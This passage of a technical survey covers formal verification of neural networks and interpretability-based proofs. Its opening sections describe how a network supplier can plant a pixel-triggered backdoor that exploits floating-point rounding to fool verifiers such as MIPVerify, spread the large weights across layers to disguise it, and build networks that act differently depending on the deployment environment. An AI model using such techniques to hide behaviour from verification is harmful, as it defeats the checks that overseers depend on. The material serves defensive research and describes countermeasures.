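A network's designer can also exploit rounding inside the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one unit computes $\omega - \omega + 1$ for some inputs, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver used by the verifier MIPVerify may in effect add the 1 earlier, lose it to rounding and get 0. The verifier then treats the unit as never active, so it misses everything the network does when the unit is active.

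They tried 500 versions of this network with 17 values of ω and three different solvers. MIPVerify was wrong every time, reporting that the whole input range belonged to one class.

They then used the unit as a switch in an ordinary MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds 1 to the digit it would otherwise have predicted (and turns 9 into 0). That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so normal testing would not reveal the change. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 can always activate the switch, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

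A weight of $2^{54}$ is easy to notice, but the designer can spread it over several layers. With 20 layers, the weights need to average only about 6.5, since $6.5^{20} \approx 2^{54}$. At ω = $2^{54}$, the disguised networks still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of trials, and at larger values they misled it in every trial.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two large weights then no longer cancel, and they differ by far more than 1, so losing the 1 no longer matters. About half the time, the change disables the backdoor permanently. Otherwise the backdoor stays active, but in their test MIPVerify then detected it for 98.3% of images. Adding the same noise to the network without a backdoor did not change the verification result for any test image. However, the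 defence targets this particular construction, and the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

### Sound for the real network, unsound for the deployed one

Some verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the resulting interval is certain to contain the real-number output. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls this theoretical soundness. It defines practical soundness as the stronger property that the bounds contain the deployed network's output, including any variation between runs. It argues that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

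In the three-number sum, a verifier that first cancels $10^8$ against $-10^8$ and then adds 1 obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. But a 32-bit network that adds the 1 first returns 0, which lies outside the interval. The verifier's proof is valid for the function over real numbers, but the computer runs a different function in floating point.

If the verifier instead used the network's order and precision, it would place $10^8 + 1$ between $10^8$ and $10^8 + 8$, and the final result between 0 and 8, an interval that contains both answers. But this requires knowing the order, and if the order can vary between runs, the verifier would have to cover every possible order. The paper therefore argues that practical soundness is much harder to compute.

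To test verifiers, the researchers built networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment. A sum like the one above can act as a switch, because its result can change with the order of addition or between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. One two-class classifier behaves normally in some environments and swaps the classes in another. The researchers tested several well-known verifiers, and attacks based on the order or precision of the arithmetic succeeded against all of them. Fixing the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited would not prevent these attacks, which work even when the verifier correctly bounds the real-number output.

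### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers for C can follow floating-point rules exactly, including the order of operations in the code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs, each containing a piece of neural network code and a property to check. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property is meant to hold in 450 of the programs and fail in the other 462.

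For most programs, the researchers determined the correct answer by trying every 32-bit input or by building the program so that the answer was known. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

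Performance fell quickly with size. For single layers with 2 to 10 entries, the tools solved 42% of the problems on average. For control networks from the verification contest, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, the average was 3%, and only CBMC solved any. Manino and colleagues put the upper limit of these tools at 64 to 512 neurons, whereas verifiers that assume real arithmetic can sometimes handle more than a million.

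Working in C also leaves some ambiguity, because the language lets each implementation determine the exact results of functions such as the exponential. A proof may therefore depend on the mathematical library. Supplying explicit code for these functions reduced wrong answers from some tools but gave the verifiers more code to analyse. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

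### How the 2026 contest checks counterexamples

Rounding makes it hard for the organisers of the verification contest to decide whether a reported counterexample is valid. Earlier contests accepted one that violated the specification's constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. This property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and the contest would have to accept both answers.

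In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running such files, on the processor of the cloud computer the tool's team had chosen. If the output also met the condition for a counterexample exactly, the answer counted as correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property counted as wrong. If the output missed the condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools. This allowance is for counterexamples that are valid in real arithmetic but land on the wrong side of the boundary because of rounding in the reference run.

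The organisers acknowledge that the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but that these decisions still depend on the software and hardware. Because the reference run also rounds its results, it could make a counterexample appear exact when the property is true over the real numbers, and the contest would then penalise a correct proof. Conversely, a false claim of proof goes unpenalised if every counterexample that the tools find falls within the tolerance.

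### Accounting for rounding

For a network that its owner trained and tested honestly, rounding is probably a minor threat compared with a poor specification. Jia and Rinard had to search extremely close to the boundary to find failures. Manino and colleagues found some further evidence in contest networks they translated into C. Contest tools had found counterexamples to 208 properties, and all but two of those properties still had a counterexample when the C code ran. This shows that most violations remain after translation, but not whether proofs still hold. The constructed failures matter much more for a network from an untrusted supplier, who can make the program's behaviour differ from what was proved by as much as they like.

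The easiest precaution is a safety margin, such as proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone has shown that the margin exceeds the possible error. For a weighted sum of $n$ terms in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard bound on the error, whatever the order of addition, is approximately

$$n \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \sum_i |w_i h_i|.$$

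For a first-layer MNIST unit with 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 5, the rounding error is at most about 0.0002. A verifier could widen the unit's range by this amount and propagate the wider range through the later layers. In a network that relies on $\omega - \omega + 1$, the sum of absolute values is enormous, which would make the widened range enormous too, and the verifier would return "unknown" instead of a false proof.

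This loosens the bounds, particularly in deep networks. The formula also doesn't cover Winograd's algorithm, which computes different sums. BFloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so each rounding error can be 65,536 times as large as in 32-bit floating point. If the hardware also adds in BFloat16, the bound is useless for a sum of this length. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is among the recent work on guarantees that account for floating-point execution.

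A verifier could avoid rounding by using exact fractions, but its proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this, and expected exact verification to be too slow. Another option is to fix the order of operations in the deployed network, so that the verifier has only one version to analyse. *TAO* describes the loss of performance and the engineering effort involved in reproducible execution as non-trivial, and any change of hardware or software may require a new proof.

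Quantised networks avoid the problem if they use only integers, because integer addition is exact and associative as long as no sum exceeds the available range. The verifier and the deployed network can then compute exactly the same function. But restricting a network to a few values can reduce its accuracy, and proofs can still be hard to find, as they were for the contest's binary traffic-sign networks.

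## Whether knowledge of a network's inner structure makes proofs easier

Most verifiers work from a network's weights without any account of what those weights do. Turing's proof about the factorial routine was short because he knew the role of each instruction and could prove a lemma about it. If researchers worked out what the parts of a trained network do, they might shorten proofs about it in the same way.

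### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used very small transformers to test whether knowing a network's inner structure makes proofs about it easier. Each network takes a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

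The largest number in a list has an exact definition, so this task avoids the problem of writing a specification. The theorem is also broader than local robustness, because it concerns every possible list $t$:

$$P\big[f(t) = \max(t)\big] \ge b.$$

Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation takes the weights of one network and returns the bound $b$, and the argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. A mistaken explanation of the network can make the bound loose but not false, because the general argument does not assume that the explanation is right.

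To find shorter calculations, the researchers first worked out how the networks find the maximum. The attention head gives each number in the list a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one. The head then raises each number's score roughly in proportion to its weight. In the list (12, 40, 7, 39), 40 gets about 77% of the weight and 39 gets 23%, so the network answers 40. The hardest lists contain several copies of a number just below the maximum. In (40, 39, 39, 39), 40 gets 53% and the three 39s together get 47%.

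Running a network on all $64^4$ (16.8 million) lists gives its exact accuracy without any of this knowledge. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of several smaller numbers is no harder for the network than the worst list in which one of them replaces the others. The calculation therefore covers only lists with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and one other. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here), but only slowly with the length of the list.

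Still shorter proofs avoid examining every combination of three numbers. They group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. They also find the worst case for some parts of the network separately. As with interval arithmetic, this can make the bound too loose, because the separate worst cases may be impossible together. Suppose a score is the sum of $y$ and $-y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The separate minima, 0 and −10.1, add up to −10.1, but the true minimum of the sum is −0.1. If we know that the second part depends mostly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first part. The first part becomes $y - y = 0$, the second becomes $z$, and the separate minima now add up to −0.1.

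The table gives average results over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Examine lists with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three, with the averaging step | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

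Using some knowledge of the network made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the bound by a further 25 points. For lists of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the proof based on three distinct numbers gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Checking every combination of three is practical with 64 possible numbers, but a language model with 50,000 tokens would have more than $10^{14}$ combinations.

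### Errors without an explanation

The explanation is approximate. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, makes up almost all of the table of attention scores for pairs of numbers, and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Keeping this pattern and bounding the rest gave an average bound of 67.5% with a careful method and 28.4% with a cruder one.

Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each of the matrices that multiply together to produce the scores. Each simplification caused a small error. Nobody knew how the errors combined, so the proof had to assume the worst case. That assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound on accuracy trivial. Proofs about features in superposition face the same difficulty.

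Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability tools would not remove the problem. The researchers suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

Bounds were tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the strength of the main attention pattern relative to the next one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This is moderate evidence that understanding helps, but it comes from one task and one design. Across types of proof, those that used more of the explanation were usually shorter but gave looser bounds, because they also discarded more detail.

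For this theorem, ordinary testing would give a tighter bound on accuracy. If a network answered 99.92% of 10,000 random lists correctly, a standard statistical bound would put its true accuracy above 98% with 99.9% confidence. Proofs are more useful for worst-case properties.

The bounds can also be used to score explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, since an accurate explanation should tighten the bound and a simple one should shorten the proof. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. A good score on this test would be harder to get by accident than the scores that sparse autoencoders with random parts nearly matched. But someone has to turn each explanation into a proof. The networks in the 2024 paper also lacked the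 layers of ordinary hidden units that most transformers have alongside attention, although Gross and colleagues announced follow-up work on small transformers with these layers.

### Circuits with guarantees

Verification can also help researchers find explanations. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test one, they replace the values of all components outside the circuit with zero, an average, or values recorded on another input, which is called patching. If the output hardly changes, they call the circuit faithful.

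Researchers usually test this on a limited set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to cover whole regions instead. Let $f$ be the network and $f_C$ the circuit with its other components patched. The first guarantee is that

$$|f_C(z) - f(z)| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within ε of any of a few chosen images. In the experiments on classifiers, $f$ was the score for the correct class. To state this as an ordinary verification problem, they joined the network to a copy containing only the circuit and gave both the same input.

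The second guarantee is that the circuit stays within δ of the network on the chosen images when the other components are patched with any values that some input in a region could produce. This addresses a common criticism of patching with zeros, that the network may never have encountered such values in training.

Their algorithm starts with the whole network and considers each component in turn, removing it only if the circuit still meets the guarantee. They compared this with a version that checked agreement only on three images, not on the inputs around them. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other networks. TaxiNet processes runway images for a taxiing aircraft.

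| Network | Components | ε | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 0.01 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second on average. Every circuit found with the verifier met the guarantee, as the algorithm ensures. These circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, most of which failed to meet it. However, a check on three images is a weak baseline. Sampling altered images as well, or using PGD to search for disagreements, might have closed much of the gap in a fraction of the verifier's computing time.

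In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, 74% of the sampled circuits still met the guarantee at ε = 0.007 on CIFAR-10, which does not support their claim that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits. At the larger ε of 0.05 on MNIST, no sampled circuit met the guarantee, but the proved circuits left out almost nothing, keeping 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. With the guarantee about patched values, the CIFAR-10 circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters.

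A circuit that has been proved to match the network closely could shorten later proofs. If the circuit's score stays within δ of the network's throughout a region, proving that the circuit's score exceeds 5 + δ there also proves that the network's score exceeds 5. But proving that the scores stay this close requires verifying the whole network together with a copy of part of it, so the circuit would save work overall only if it could be reused for many later properties.

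### How small a circuit has to be

A circuit that contains nearly everything explains little, so researchers look for small ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, which a toy network can illustrate. It has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Combining all six components with ⊕ gives $x_2$, because equal terms cancel.

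| Circuit | Standard it meets | What removing components does |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, but removing $v_6$ does not |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal | Removing any one breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group breaks it |
| $v_1$ | Smallest possible | No working circuit has fewer components |

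Removing components one at a time always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property because $v_1$ is faithful alone but not together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if the verifier checks both guarantees together, the region for patched values includes the region for inputs, and any values that different components take on different inputs can also occur together on a single input.

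The last condition is strong. For example, if one component returns $x$ and another returns $1 - x$, each can equal 1, but no input makes both equal 1. Components that depend on the same pixels will often be related in a similar way. If the condition fails, the circuit is still faithful but may not be subset-minimal.

### The complexity of finding explanations

Finding an explanation can be harder in the worst case than verifying a network. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied questions about why a model gave its answer, for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income, or has both savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with a high income and savings but no guarantor, the high income alone is a sufficient reason for approval, because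 the bank would approve the loan whatever the other two facts were. Changing only the income would also reverse the decision.

They compared ReLU networks with a single linear unit and with a kind of decision diagram that includes decision trees.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ facts reverse the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
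| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ facts? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Asking whether a given number of changes can reverse the answer is the yes-or-no version of searching for the nearest adversarial example. Checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem in which some inputs are fixed and the rest can take any value. Finding a small sufficient reason requires searching through candidates and checking each one in this way, which places the problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. Complete problems for this class would probably remain hard even if a computer could solve NP-complete problems instantly. #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems, and most researchers believe its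 hardest problems are harder still.

These results support the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than decision trees, but they don't give a single ranking of all models, because a linear unit is easier to analyse than a decision diagram for one question and harder for another. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which usually depends on what people can understand.

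Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about circuits in ordinary feed-forward networks. One question is whether some set of at most $u$ neurons, running alone, gives the same output as the whole network for a single input. Testing one set takes one run, but a network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ sets, and the problem is NP-hard. If the set has to match the network on every input, testing even one set is a verification problem. Some of the questions they studied are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

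For many of these questions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, including algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Limiting the network's depth doesn't make the search for sufficient circuits tractable either. Barceló and colleagues did find some evidence that shallow networks are easier to interpret, but their result concerns facts about the input, not neurons.

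A quasi-minimal circuit, which works but breaks when we remove one known neuron, is much easier to find. We can put the neurons in a fixed order and remove the first half. If the circuit still works, we remove more, and if it fails, we restore some. Each test halves the remaining range, so the search takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, so it helps us find a neuron that matters but doesn't give us a short explanation.

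As with verification, these are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the failures of existing methods to find faithful circuits suggest the problem is also hard in practice. Those failures could also come from poor methods, so they are weak evidence about how hard typical networks are to analyse.

### Proposals for guaranteed safe systems

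Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems far larger than any of these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Christian Szegedy and colleagues propose giving each system a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be a sound upper limit on the probability of violating the specification.

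The guarantee may fail if the world model is wrong. In collision avoidance, for example, proving that two aircraft never collide requires a model of how both move after each piece of advice, including what the other pilot might do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model need not be complete, because the detail required depends on the specification and how the system is used. But they say it should cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possibilities.

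This reply is reasonable for aircraft, whose speeds and turning rates have physical limits, but overestimation has the same drawback as a loose relaxation. If the model allows the other aircraft to make any physically possible turn, there may be no advice that always prevents a collision, and so no safety guarantee to prove. If it allows only normal turns, the guarantee does not cover a pilot who makes an unusual one. For a system that answers open-ended requests, someone would also have to define harm in terms of the world model's variables, which is at least as hard as defining a cat in terms of pixels.

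Researchers also disagree about scale. Hadad and colleagues expect the reach of their method to grow as verifiers improve. Gross and colleagues are more cautious and call it an open question whether proofs based on interpretability can reach larger models. They point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. They think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can produce faithful explanations of larger models.

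Existing results give reason for caution about whether knowledge of a network's inner structure makes proofs easier. Ordinary verifiers have worked on networks as large as VGG16, but only for limited sets of changes to given images. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds that cover every possible input, but only for networks of about 8,300 weights on an exactly defined task. Even for these networks, small errors that nobody could explain made the bounds from the shortest proofs much weaker.
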